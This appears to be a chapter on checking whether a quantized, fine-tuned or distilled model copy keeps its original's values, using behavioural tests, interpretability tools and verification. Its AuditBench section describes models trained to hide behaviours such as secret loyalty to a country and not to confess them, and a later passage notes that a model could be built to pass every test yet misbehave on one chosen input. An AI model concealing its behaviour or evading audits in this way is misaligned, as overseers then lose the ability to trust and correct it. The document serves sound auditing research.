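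The most useful dilemmas for testing values are those on which the two teachers disagree. Suppose the original and the other teacher disagree on 120 of 1,000 dilemmas. On the remaining 880, each student matches the original 850 times. On the 120, the real student sides with the original 90 times and the control 40 times. Overall agreement with the original is then 94% for the student and 89% for the control, a gap of only five points. On the disputed dilemmas it is 75% against 33%, so the student clearly learned something particular to the original. But the student also departed from the original on a quarter of the disputed dilemmas, compared with 6% of all dilemmas.

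The other teacher should have noticeably different priorities, or the two teachers will differ on too few dilemmas. The control needs the same starting weights, prompts and training settings as the student.

As with a fine-tuned copy, the tester should include kinds of situation that the distillation data left out. For a student, it also helps to run its starting model on the same items. Where the starting model and the original choose differently, the student's choice suggests which of them it follows. If the student follows the original in the kinds of situation it trained on and the starting model elsewhere, it has learned the original's answers in those situations but not the priority behind them.

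**Shared mistakes are better evidence of imitation than shared correct answers.** When both models answer a factual question correctly, the student may have learned the answer from other data. Suppose the original gets 100 four-option questions wrong, and an unrelated model gets 60 of those right. If the unrelated model's 40 errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it will match the original's answer about 13 times. A student that matches it 45 times has probably imitated the original. Some wrong answers are likely for any model, so the control student should answer the same questions.

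For moral dilemmas, the tester can instead use ones where the original chooses differently from most other models. For example, the original might advise people to keep quiet about a friend's debts when nearly every other model would advise telling the friend's wife. A student that gives the more usual advice has not kept the original's values on that point, even if the advice seems sensible.

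## Comparing what happens inside the two models

A tester who has the weights of both the student and the original can compare how they arrive at their answers, as well as the answers themselves. This might reveal a difference that no test dilemma brought out, such as an exception for children in danger that only the original would make.

### Why comparing weights can mislead

Two networks can have different weights in every position and still compute the same function. For example, a tiny network might score how strongly to advise telling a secret. Its inputs are the seriousness of the promise, *p*, and the size of the harm, *h*, both at least 0. Each of its two hidden units multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum to the output, or 0 if the sum is negative.

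| | Unit 1: weights on *p*, *h* | Unit 1: output weight | Unit 2: weights on *p*, *h* | Unit 2: output weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 1, 0 | −1 | 0, 1 | 2 |
| Copy | 0, 1 | 2 | 1, 0 | −1 |

Both networks compute 2*h* − *p*, so a promise of 2 and a harm of 3 give a score of 4 in each. The copy has the same two units in the opposite order, so all six of its weights differ from those in the same positions in the original.

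A layer of *n* units has *n*! possible orders, a count that *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) traces to a 1990 paper by Hecht-Nielsen. Ten units have 3,628,800. Rescaling adds infinitely many more versions. For units like these, according to *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), multiplying the weights into a unit by any positive number and dividing the weight out of it by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, describe similar freedoms in the attention layers of language models, where a change to one matrix can cancel a change to another.

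Nor does a small difference in weights guarantee similar conduct, as Kaya's experiment with half-size rounding errors showed.

Direct comparison works when someone made the copy by altering the original's weights. Quantization and fine-tuning leave every unit in its place, so the tester can subtract one set of weights from the other. *Watch the Weights* (2025) does this for each weight matrix in a fine-tuned model, then finds the few directions in which the difference changes the layer's output most. It argues that these directions encode the main abilities that fine-tuning introduced, and uses them to monitor the model. A tester could look at which prompts push the copy's activations furthest along these directions. If those prompts are all about betrayal, the tester should examine the copy's loyalty more closely.

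For a student that started from different weights, the subtraction is meaningless. The tester has to compare activations instead, and there are several ways to do it, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Method | What the tester needs | Result | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation similarity | The same texts for both models | One score from 0 to 1 | Small but important parts hardly affect the score |
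| Probe | A few hundred labelled prompts | How well a classifier built on the original sorts the copy's activations | The probe reads information that the model doesn't use |
| Sparse autoencoder | A tool trained on the original's activations | A correlation for each feature | A feature can change without affecting choices, and the reverse |
| Crosscoder | Millions of paired activations | Lists of shared features and features found in only one model | Most features on the "only one model" list make no difference to behaviour |
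| Intervention | A feature and a set of dilemmas | The change in each model's choices | A strong push disrupts the model in general |

### Similarity of activations

The usual measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. The tester runs the same *n* texts through both models and records the activations at one layer of each. Let *X* be the table of the original's activations, with one row per text, and *Y* the copy's, both shifted so that every column averages zero. Then

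CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score is high if texts with similar activations in the original also have similar activations in the copy. Reordering or rotating the units leaves it unchanged, and the two layers can have different widths. As *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) points out, however, a high score doesn't identify which features the models share.

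CKA can miss a change in values, because values may account for only a small part of the activity in a layer. Suppose 90% of the variation in the original's activations reflects the subject of the text and 10% reflects how much loyalty is at stake. If the copy keeps the first part exactly and loses the second, CKA is 90/√(90² + 10²), or 0.994, which most people would read as a near-perfect match.

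*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. Pairs of models that gave different answers had a higher average CKA (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). Networks with random weights scored 0.864 with one another, while trained ones scored 0.612, so a high score can come from the models' design rather than from anything they learned. The models were unrelated, and results may differ for a copy and its original, but these findings are a reason not to treat CKA as a measure of agreement.

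Similarity also depended heavily on the stage of the calculation. Usama and Chang split each model at the first layer where they could predict from its activations whether its answer would be right. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. A tester who samples only early layers will therefore mostly learn that both models processed the same question.

A CKA score can also be misleadingly low. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models that were trained to have low CKA scores and reached them while their outputs stayed very similar. CKA takes little compute and can help locate the layer at which a copy starts to differ from its original, but neither a high nor a low score is strong evidence about values.

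### Probes

A linear probe looks for one chosen thing. The tester collects prompts with a known label, such as harmful or harmless, records the original's activations *x* at one layer, and fits a classifier:

score = *w* · *x* + *b*

The probe's weights *w* define a direction in the space of activations, and prompts whose activations lie further along it get higher scores. The tester applies the same *w* and *b* to the copy's activations. If the probe still separates the two kinds of prompt, the copy represents the difference between them in much the same way as the original.

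In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four models that had not yet been trained as assistants. Tsatsos then applied the probes to two successors of each model: the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger R1 model. The probes' AUC was 0.88 to 0.93 on the original models and changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the successors.

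The direction from harmless to harmful prompts had nevertheless turned by 17 to 35 degrees. A 30-degree turn alone would leave cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the two groups. The probes kept 88% to 98% of it on the distilled models, where the direction had turned 30 to 35 degrees. Part of the turn was probably into directions that the probes don't measure. Directions unrelated to safety had turned by similar amounts, so the angle is a poor sign that a particular value has changed.

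AUC can stay the same even when the scores shift, because it depends only on their order. On a second set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%. A tester should therefore compare the scores as well as the AUC.

Those false alarms also show that a probe may respond to alarming words. On prompts designed to prevent this, a classifier that saw only the text reached an AUC of 0.73, well below the probes. On the second set it reached 0.64, and one of the probes beat it by only 0.03. A probe for loyalty could have the same problem. If it has learned to recognise stories about promises, it will work just as well on a copy that understands promises but no longer cares about them. It would be better to train the probe on similar stories that differ in whether the original chose loyalty.

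Even a probe that predicts choices may rely on information that the model doesn't use. Usama and Chang trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly and applied them to other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 63% for always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers deleted the part of the activations that the probes relied on, only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers changed, depending on the procedure.

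For models of different sizes, the tester first has to learn a map from one model's activations to the other's. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), probes transferred with such a map worked reasonably well on most datasets but badly on those about code and human languages. Retraining the probes fixed the problem, so the second model did have the information. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that a copy has lost something.

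### Sparse autoencoder features

A probe finds only what the tester thought to label. A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of features without labels. It is a small network whose encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and whose decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the active features' directions:

activation ≈ *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

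Someone then names each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) used this tool to compare Google's Gemma-2-2B with copies made by simple rounding. He used the autoencoder built for the original on every model, and ran them all on the same 500,000 tokens. For each feature, he calculated the correlation between its values in the original and in the copy. A feature "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9, was "degraded" if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and was "damaged" if it was below 0.5.

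| Bits | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

The 7-bit copy predicted text better than the original despite its degraded features. The 6-bit copy also did better than the original in a second perplexity test, which gave the models more context, although only about half of its features survived. These improvements are hard to interpret because the original's perplexity was very high for a model like this (459 in the main test and 46 in the second), so something about the set-up may have favoured the rounded copies. The feature results don't depend on the perplexity tests.

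The share of features that survives depends on the cutoff. In a smaller model rounded to 6 bits, 80% of features survived with a cutoff of 0.80, 62% with 0.90 and 44% with 0.95. The method adds no noise, since comparing the smaller model with itself gave a correlation of 1. Weak features were the most likely to be lost. In Gemma at 6 bits, 92% of the features in the top quarter by peak strength survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. Pruning to a similar perplexity damaged largely the same features, so a tester who has checked a rounded copy has some idea where to look in a pruned one.

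### Why a blurred feature need not mean a changed value

Duan ran no test of behaviour, and the correlation alone can mislead in both directions. Suppose a model keeps a secret whenever its loyalty feature is stronger than 4 and otherwise tells. Here are four dilemmas and two copies:

| | Dilemma 1 | Dilemma 2 | Dilemma 3 | Dilemma 4 | Correlation with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Original | 1: tell | 3: tell | 5: keep | 7: keep | |
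| Copy A | 3: tell | 1: tell | 7: keep | 5: keep | 0.6 |
| Copy B | 0.5: tell | 1.5: tell | 2.5: tell | 3.5: tell | 1.0 |

Copy A's loyalty feature is badly degraded by Duan's standard, but Copy A makes the same choice as the original in every case. Copy B's feature correlates perfectly with the original's, because correlation ignores changes of scale, but it is half as strong in every case and Copy B never keeps a secret. Only Copy B's values have changed. A tester should compare each feature's average strength as well as its correlation, and then check whether the copy's choices changed.

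In a real model, a choice also depends on many features at once, so the errors in individual features may cancel out. Duan cites earlier work in which the features that best survived pruning were not necessarily the ones whose removal mattered most.

The autoencoder itself causes further errors. Duan cites research showing that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts can learn substantially different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that good scores on functional tests don't guarantee that the same features will recur. A tester who trains one autoencoder on the original and another on the copy would probably find apparent differences even between identical models. Using one autoencoder for both avoids this problem, but it may fit the copy poorly. Tsatsos describes work by Kissane and colleagues in which an autoencoder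 trained on a model before chat training did almost as well on the chat version as one trained for that version. For a different model, an autoencoder trained before chat training reconstructed the chat version's activations poorly. The tester should check how well the autoencoder reconstructs both models' activations before comparing features.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) explains that the encoder makes its largest errors when features are correlated, and that wrong feature values lead to wrong interpretations even if the decoder rebuilds the activation well. Loyalty, trust and honesty often come up in the same stories, so a tool could easily attribute the effects of one to another.

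### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns a single set of features for two models. It reads the activations of both on the same text, computes one list of feature values and rebuilds each model's activations from that list. Every feature *i* therefore has two directions, **d**ᵢ in the original and **e**ᵢ in the copy. Comparing their lengths shows how far the feature belongs to the copy:

copy's share = ‖**e**ᵢ‖ / (‖**d**ᵢ‖ + ‖**e**ᵢ‖)

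A share near 0.5 means both models have the feature. A share near 1 suggests the feature is new in the copy, and a share near 0 suggests the copy has lost it. If a loyalty feature has length 3 in the original and 1 in the copy, the share is 1/(3 + 1), or 0.25.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss small changes because they are trained to reconstruct both models' activations with a limited number of active features. A feature that appears often in both models improves the reconstruction far more than one that fine-tuning changed in a few situations. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) adds a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the two models' activations. It also reserves 80% of the features for that difference, so the shared features can't absorb it.

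Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten models with known changes, including false beliefs about baking, emergent misalignment and a fondness for cats learned from numbers. A test counted as a success if adding one of the model's three most prominent features to the activations changed the behaviour as expected, and the texts that activated that feature most fitted the planted change. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, while earlier designs succeeded on between four and six. In a control with two identical models, the shares ranged from 0.492 to 0.506, close to an even split, so the method didn't produce a false difference.

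In the misaligned models, one feature controlled bad conduct and another controlled refusals. Adding the bad-conduct feature to the original model made it misbehave too. Fine-tuning had apparently made an existing tendency easier to trigger, which a tester looking only for entirely new features might overlook. The cat preference was the hardest case. Its feature had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and adding it to the original model made that model mention dogs and dolphins as well.

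Crosscoders can also compare models of different designs. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved 5% of the features for differences between a Llama model from Meta and a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Qwen feature produced propaganda, and weakening it produced franker answers about Tiananmen Square. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

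Whether a search finds such a feature depends partly on chance. The broad party feature appeared in all five training runs, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and narrower features, on subjects such as Taiwan and Hong Kong, in two or three. Repeating the search is worthwhile because, if a single run has a 50% chance of finding a feature, five independent runs will all miss it only about 3% of the time.

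Most of the features that the method assigned to one model had no meaningful effect on behaviour. In an artificial test with 102 known differences, the new design found more of them than earlier ones did, but it usually raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because someone can check and dismiss a false alarm, whereas nobody will follow up a difference that the method missed. They recommend the method for finding leads. It found one difference they hadn't expected, a mechanism in an OpenAI model for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text.

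A feature found in only one model also doesn't show that the other lacks the idea. Llama may represent the party's views along several directions or in a more complicated form. A student whose design differs from its teacher's could represent the same priority in a form that the crosscoder can't match to the teacher's.

### Reading the traces of fine-tuning

A much simpler comparison can work as well for a copy trained on a narrow subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used four steps:

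1. Run the original and the copy on 10,000 ordinary web texts.
2. Subtract the original's activations from the copy's at each of the first five tokens, and average the differences over all the texts.
3. Translate each average difference into the words it most strongly suggests.
4. Add the difference, amplified, to the copy's activations while it answers ordinary questions, and see what it starts to talk about.

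The web texts were unrelated to the training data, but the results often revealed what that data was about. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks" and "investments". When asked for a joke about a barista, the amplified model recommended high-growth stocks.

The researchers gave these results to an AI investigator and let it question both models up to five times. It identified the general subject or aim of the training for 91% of 33 altered models. An investigator that could only chat did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. On specific details, the first investigator earned high grades for 30% of models, compared with 1% for the chat-only investigator.

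These traces seem to come from training on examples about a single subject. Adding a tenth as much ordinary web text as training examples weakened the traces considerably, and when the amounts were equal, no investigator's average grade was above the level for naming the general subject. The broad training that turns a raw model into an assistant left little or no trace. A clear trace is therefore a good reason to examine a copy's conduct in that area, but we learn little from finding none in a copy trained on a varied mixture, which most developers would use.

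### Changing a feature and watching the choices

An intervention tests whether a feature affects what a model does. The tester takes a direction **v**, such as one for loyalty, adds it to the activations at some strength *α* while the model considers a dilemma, and records how the probabilities of its choices change:

new activation = old activation + *α***v**

*BACH-V* (2026) uses a probe to find a direction for a human value, pushes a model's activations along it, and measures how the model's choices shift over identical scenarios.

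To compare an original with its copy, the tester gives both the same series of pushes. Suppose these are the rates at which the two models advise telling:

| Push towards loyalty | Original | Copy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 unit | 35% | 48% |
| 2 units | 20% | 47% |

Without a push, the models look the same, but the copy's choices hardly depend on this direction. The copy may have stopped giving much weight to loyalty, or it may represent loyalty along another direction. To find out which, the tester can use the same prompts to derive a direction from the copy's activations, then repeat the series. If this new direction affects the copy as the old one affected the original, the copy represents loyalty along a different direction, and the priority may well be intact.

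One model's activations may be larger than the other's, so a sensible unit for measuring a push is the typical variation along the direction in each model. The tester also needs a control direction. Minder and colleagues warn that a completely random one may have almost no effect, which would make any real feature look important by comparison. For their control, they used differences between activations from unrelated places in ordinary chats. Strong pushes can also make a model incoherent, so the tester should discard results from any strength at which the model no longer answers sensibly.

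A tester can also repair one part of a copy to find out what caused a changed choice. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) compares three versions of the same compressed activation: one left alone, one with selected features set to zero, and one with those features restored to their original values. Whatever the autoencoder can't describe passes through unchanged, so its own errors don't affect the result. Suppose a compressed copy now tells a friend to keep the bus driver's blackouts secret. If restoring only the features for danger to children brings back the original's advice, blurring those features caused the change. If it doesn't, the tester should look for another cause.

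An intervention developed in one model can also work in a model with a different design. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction for sycophancy, or excessive flattery, from Llama and translated it into Qwen's activations using the features that the crosscoder had found in both models. Qwen then flattered the user in a very similar way.

### How well these tools find values

A value here means a priority, whereas flattery is close to a character trait. A single direction doesn't show how a model ranks two values. One way to measure the ranking could be to push the model along each value's direction separately and compare the effects. If one unit of loyalty lowers the original's rate of telling by 15 points and one unit of concern about harm raises it by 30, concern about harm has twice the effect. If each changes the copy's rate by 15 points, their relative weight has changed, even if both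 features survived. None of the studies above measured such a ratio, so a tester would first have to show that it predicts real choices.

A direction labelled "loyalty" also may not capture the value itself. In Schwartz's theory, some values support each other and others conflict, so pushing a model towards one value should also strengthen compatible values and weaken conflicting ones. *Steering Geometry* (2026) tests directions against this structure and notes that the way researchers derive them does not guarantee that they will follow it. A direction might produce the expected answers through a shortcut, such as making the model use warmer words. Running this test in both models would show whether a push towards loyalty has the same side effects in each.

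Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest practical test, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. Several of the behaviours resemble values, such as secret loyalty to a country, opposition to AI regulation and concern for animals. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

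With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool used a second AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue, and raised the success rate to 58.0% without looking inside the model. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, and pushing the model towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%. On one group of models, tools that use internal states raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they made almost no difference on models trained with example conversations. The investigator also missed some useful evidence by using a tool too little or failing to separate its signal from noise.

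Honesty steering did poorly partly because of the tool used. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tried a better honesty direction on two groups of the same models, both trained on documents describing their behaviour. With it, the investigator found 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours, compared with 35% to 39% using the earlier tool and 42% to 44% with no steering.

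The investigators in *AuditBench* also had a harder job than someone checking a copy, because their tools examined only the altered model. Minder and colleagues gave their investigator the difference between the altered model and its original, and it did far better, though the models it examined were probably easier. Someone who has the original should use it in every internal test. The results for chat tools are a good reason to keep running behavioural tests as well.

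### What a clean comparison leaves out

If a tool finds no difference, the models may still differ in something it doesn't measure. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder accounted for about 82% of the variation in the activations, a good score for such tools. A priority that depends on the other 18% could disappear without changing any of the crosscoder's features. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes a test for this kind of gap, which replaces a model's activations with the tool's reconstruction and lets the model continue from there. If the model then gives different advice about secrets, the tool has missed something that the advice depends on, and matching features in the original and the copy are weak evidence that the copy has the same values.

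The comparison can also miss changes because of the texts and layers it uses. Duan counted only features that were active on more than 0.1% of tokens, which left 7,144 of Gemma's 16,384. That threshold is reasonable for measuring general damage, but a feature that represents betraying a friend to save a child might well be among the other 9,240. The tester should include many texts about the values in question, so that such features are active often enough to be counted. The autoencoder read only one layer, so it could not detect a change that first appears in a later one.

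Planted changes, which can check a test battery, can also show how much an internal tool misses. Suppose the tool flags 60% of the versions with altered priorities and 10% of those trained on something harmless, and the tester initially thought there was a 20% chance that the real copy had changed. After a clean result, that chance is

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 10%

The comparison has halved the doubt, and even that estimate may be too optimistic, because planted changes usually come from narrow training, which leaves unusually clear traces. Mixing ordinary data into the training of the versions with planted changes would make the estimate more realistic.

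## Whether matching behaviour proves matching values

Suppose a copy has passed every test so far. The argument that it has kept the original's values then goes like this:

1. The copy chose as the original did on the tests, within the tolerance.
2. So it would also choose as the original does in situations nobody tested.
3. So it has the original's values.

Test results directly support only claims about how the copy behaved during the tests. Predicting how it will behave in other situations, or claiming that the original's values produce its behaviour, requires further inference.

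### From tested situations to untested ones

Glukhov points out that tests can refute equivalence but not establish it. This is because neural networks can approximate almost any pattern of answers. Ordinary software at least has a specification of what each function should do, whereas a trained model learns its behaviour from data, and no specification fixes its answer to every dilemma.

Glukhov still thinks it makes sense to compare models. He proposes a hierarchy of equivalence relations because a 4-bit copy may behave similarly enough to its original to count as the same model under one relation, but differ enough in internal structure to count as a different model under another. He argues that without a stated relation, similar scores show only that both models are adequate for the task. A company that records its copy as an "update" rather than a "new model" has implicitly chosen a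 relation.

Random sampling can support one such relation. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) treats two programs *f* and *g* as approximately equivalent if they rarely disagree on inputs *x* from a stated population:

Pr[*f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*)] ≤ *ε*

If a tester draws dilemmas at random from users' conversations in March, the results are good evidence about how often the copy and the original would disagree in the rest of that month's conversations. They are much weaker evidence about their disagreement rate in a new app for teenagers. For rare failures, the results give only an upper limit on the rate.

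Henry Rice's 1953 theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they agree on every input. The theorem doesn't apply to a language model with a limit on the length of its input, because the number of possible inputs is finite, but there are far too many to try. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. As Glukhov warns, someone who wants to deceive a tester can also build a model that passes every test but behaves differently on one particular input, so comparing answers alone can't rule out deception.

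### A machine that looks up its answers

Even if a copy behaved exactly like the original in every situation, the two might not have the same values. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation of a certain length. After each remark someone types, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the one so far and types the next line. Block argued that this machine has no intelligence of its own, although it talks like an intelligent person, because the programmers did all the thinking.

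A machine could imitate a mind's values by looking up stored answers. Suppose someone uses a table to record the original's advice on every possible short dilemma. The table would contain the same advice the original gives, such as to tell the school about a bus driver's blackouts and to keep quiet about a surprise party. But nothing in the table represents promises or children, and the entry about the bus driver has no connection to a similar entry about a pilot. If values are inner states that cause choices, as Fodor holds, the table has no values.

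Block only needed a machine with a table of 10⁵⁰⁰ entries to be possible in principle, because he was attacking the idea that the right behaviour is enough, by definition, for intelligence. Nobody could build such a table, which is reassuring for a tester. A model with a few billion weights can't store a separate answer to every dilemma, so it must use a common method for many of them. It could still have memorised answers to famous dilemmas, and its common method could differ from the original's.

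### One pattern of choices, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make a related argument that doesn't need an impossible machine. They divide an agent into a goal, which gives points to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the goal into choices. An observer sees only the choices. Here are three agents that make the same ones:

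| Blackouts: points for telling, keeping quiet | Surprise party: points for telling, keeping quiet | Planner | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Picks the action with the most points | Tell, keep quiet |
| −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Picks the action with the fewest points | Tell, keep quiet |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Ignores the points and follows a fixed list | Tell, keep quiet |

The agent in the second row has the opposite goal from the one in the first, but always chooses the worst option for achieving it. The agent in the third row has no goal at all. Adding more dilemmas doesn't help, because an observer could extend all three rows to cover them. Any goal fits any set of choices if the agent's way of pursuing it is strange enough.

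The difference would matter if someone improved the planner. If a developer trained the second agent to pursue its goal competently, it would start to hide the blackouts and spoil the party. An assistant that inferred the wrong goal from a person's behaviour and pursued it well could also do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever such an assistant does, the person might have a goal for which the loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

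One response is to prefer the simplest explanation, measured by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the goal. The second agent is then about as simple as the first, since reversing both parts takes only two minus signs. The third is close to the simplest explanation possible. A realistic description of a person is probably longer, because it has to include biases such as how far an irrelevant number changes what the person will pay for chocolate. The argument for this last point is informal, and the results assume a reasonable programming language, since a program's length depends on the language.

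"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that inferring goals from behaviour requires "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation can't supply these assumptions. People routinely make such assumptions about one another and often agree on them, which is presumably why they take a friend's help as a sign of goodwill rather than a failed attempt to do harm.

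### Which goals behaviour can tell apart

A tester might reasonably assume that the original and the copy plan in the same way. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what an observer can learn about an agent's goal when the observer knows how the agent plans. They assumed unlimited data and environments with finitely many states.

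If an agent always takes the best action, its choices show which action it values most but not by how much. An original that gives telling 10 points and keeping quiet 9 would match a copy that gives them 10 and 0. An agent that chooses with some randomness reveals more. In a common model of such choices,

(chance of telling)/(chance of keeping quiet) = exp(*β* × (value of telling − value of keeping quiet))

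where *β* measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. With *β* = 1, an agent that tells 73% of the time values telling by 1 point more, and one that tells 95% of the time values it by about 2.9 points more. This is another reason to compare rates over repeated answers. But a copy with twice the *β* and half the difference in value would have the same rates, so the tester also has to assume that *β* hasn't changed.

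Even then, two kinds of difference between goals do not show up in behaviour, and one of them is harmless. Suppose the copy gains 4.5 points for opening a draft message to the school and loses 5 at the next step, whether it sends the message or deletes it. If each step of delay multiplies the value of points by 0.9, the gain and the loss cancel exactly. The copy therefore makes the same choices as it would without them, in any environment.

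The other kind can be dangerous. Suppose a school that learns of the blackouts may either handle the news discreetly or let it leak. The original gives telling 6 points in both cases, while the copy gives it 12 if the school is discreet and 0 if the news leaks. Both give keeping quiet 4 points. Their average values for telling then depend on the school:

| Chance of a leak | Original's value for telling | Copy's value for telling | Value of keeping quiet |
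|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 6 | 1.2 | 4 |

At the first school, no amount of data on their choices would distinguish the two models. At the second, the original still favours telling and the copy favours keeping quiet. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that two goals that are indistinguishable in one environment can differ in any way at all wherever another environment changes the probabilities of an action's outcomes. This depends on goals being able to reward outcomes as well as actions.

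Testers should vary the likely consequences in their dilemmas, for example by describing one school as discreet and another as careless. They can also ask each model to compare the outcomes directly. According to Skalse and colleagues, noisy comparisons between possible sequences of events would, in the ideal case, determine the reward for everything that can happen. A real model's comparisons might not match its actions, and it may not have a fixed reward function.

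### Why a copy is not an arbitrary rival

These results concern an observer who knows little beyond an agent's choices, but a tester often knows how the copy was made. Quantization, for example, rounds a model's weights and isn't aimed at changing its goal. To turn the first agent in the table of three into the second, rounding would have to exactly reverse both the goal and the planner. Reversing only one would produce terrible advice that any test would catch. So for a quantized copy, matching behaviour over a wide range of situations is strong evidence of matching values, and the main doubt is whether the range was wide enough.

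Simplicity supports this argument less than the copy's history does, because "the same as the original" is only a slightly shorter description than "the original with its goal and planner reversed".

Fine-tuning and distillation leave more room for doubt, because training rewards the right answers whatever motive produces them. A student's motive can differ from its teacher's without being perverse. If the teacher keeps secrets out of loyalty, the student might learn loyalty, or it might learn to say whatever sounds discreet. Suppose a loyal student would match the teacher on 98% of dilemmas like those in its training, and a merely discreet-sounding one on 95%. Ten independent matches would then favour loyalty by only about 1.4 to 1. On unfamiliar dilemmas where the two motives often lead to different answers, the rates might be 95% and 50%, and ten independent matches would favour loyalty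 by about 600 to 1.

Dispositionalists would reject the puzzle about opposite goals. They would say that an agent that reliably protects the children wants them to be safe, and that claiming it secretly has the opposite goal and always fails adds nothing. Even the stored table would have the original's values for the situations it covers. However, dispositionalists count what a mind would do in every situation as part of its values, so the copy that cares about leaks differs from the original even if it has only encountered schools where a leak is as likely as not. A dispositionalist can therefore infer values from behaviour but still has to worry about situations nobody tested.

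Nobody sees all of a model's behaviour, so the philosophical disagreement will rarely decide a practical case. It matters most if the owner plans to train the copy further, because models that behave alike but work differently inside can respond differently to the same training, as they did in the Korean experiments.

### What a formal proof involves

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a chosen range, including any that a deceiver has picked. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) uses the example of replacing an image classifier with a smaller, faster one. The strongest claim is that both networks give every possible image the same label. A more practical claim is that they agree on a chosen set of images and on all versions of them with slightly different brightness. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) describes two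 standard definitions of equivalence:

- **ε-equivalence:** for every input in the range, the two networks' outputs differ by less than *ε*.
- **Top-1 equivalence:** for every input in the range, the two networks give the same answer the highest score.

To prove such a claim, software calculates with ranges of inputs instead of single values. Take the tiny network that scored how strongly to advise telling a secret as 2*h* − *p*, where *h* is the harm and *p* the seriousness of the promise. Suppose rounding changes this to 1.9*h* − *p*, and both inputs run from 0 to 3. The original's score is between −3 and 6, and the copy's is between −3 and 5.7. From those ranges alone, the software can prove only that the scores differ by at most 9. But if it tracks the difference between the networks from the start, *p* cancels out and leaves 0.1*h*, which is at most 0.3.

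This method is called differential verification. *ReluDiff* (2020), an early example, could prove in a single pass that two identical networks were equivalent, where the other existing tools had failed. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) explains that the method works best for networks with the same design and similar weights. It therefore suits quantized copies better than distilled students.

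Larger networks are harder to check because each unit outputs 0 when its sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. If a range of inputs includes both cases, the software has to approximate or treat them separately, and *n* such units can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that checking top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete, as earlier work had shown for ε-equivalence. A counterexample is therefore easy to confirm, but there is probably no fast way to rule out counterexamples for every pair of networks.

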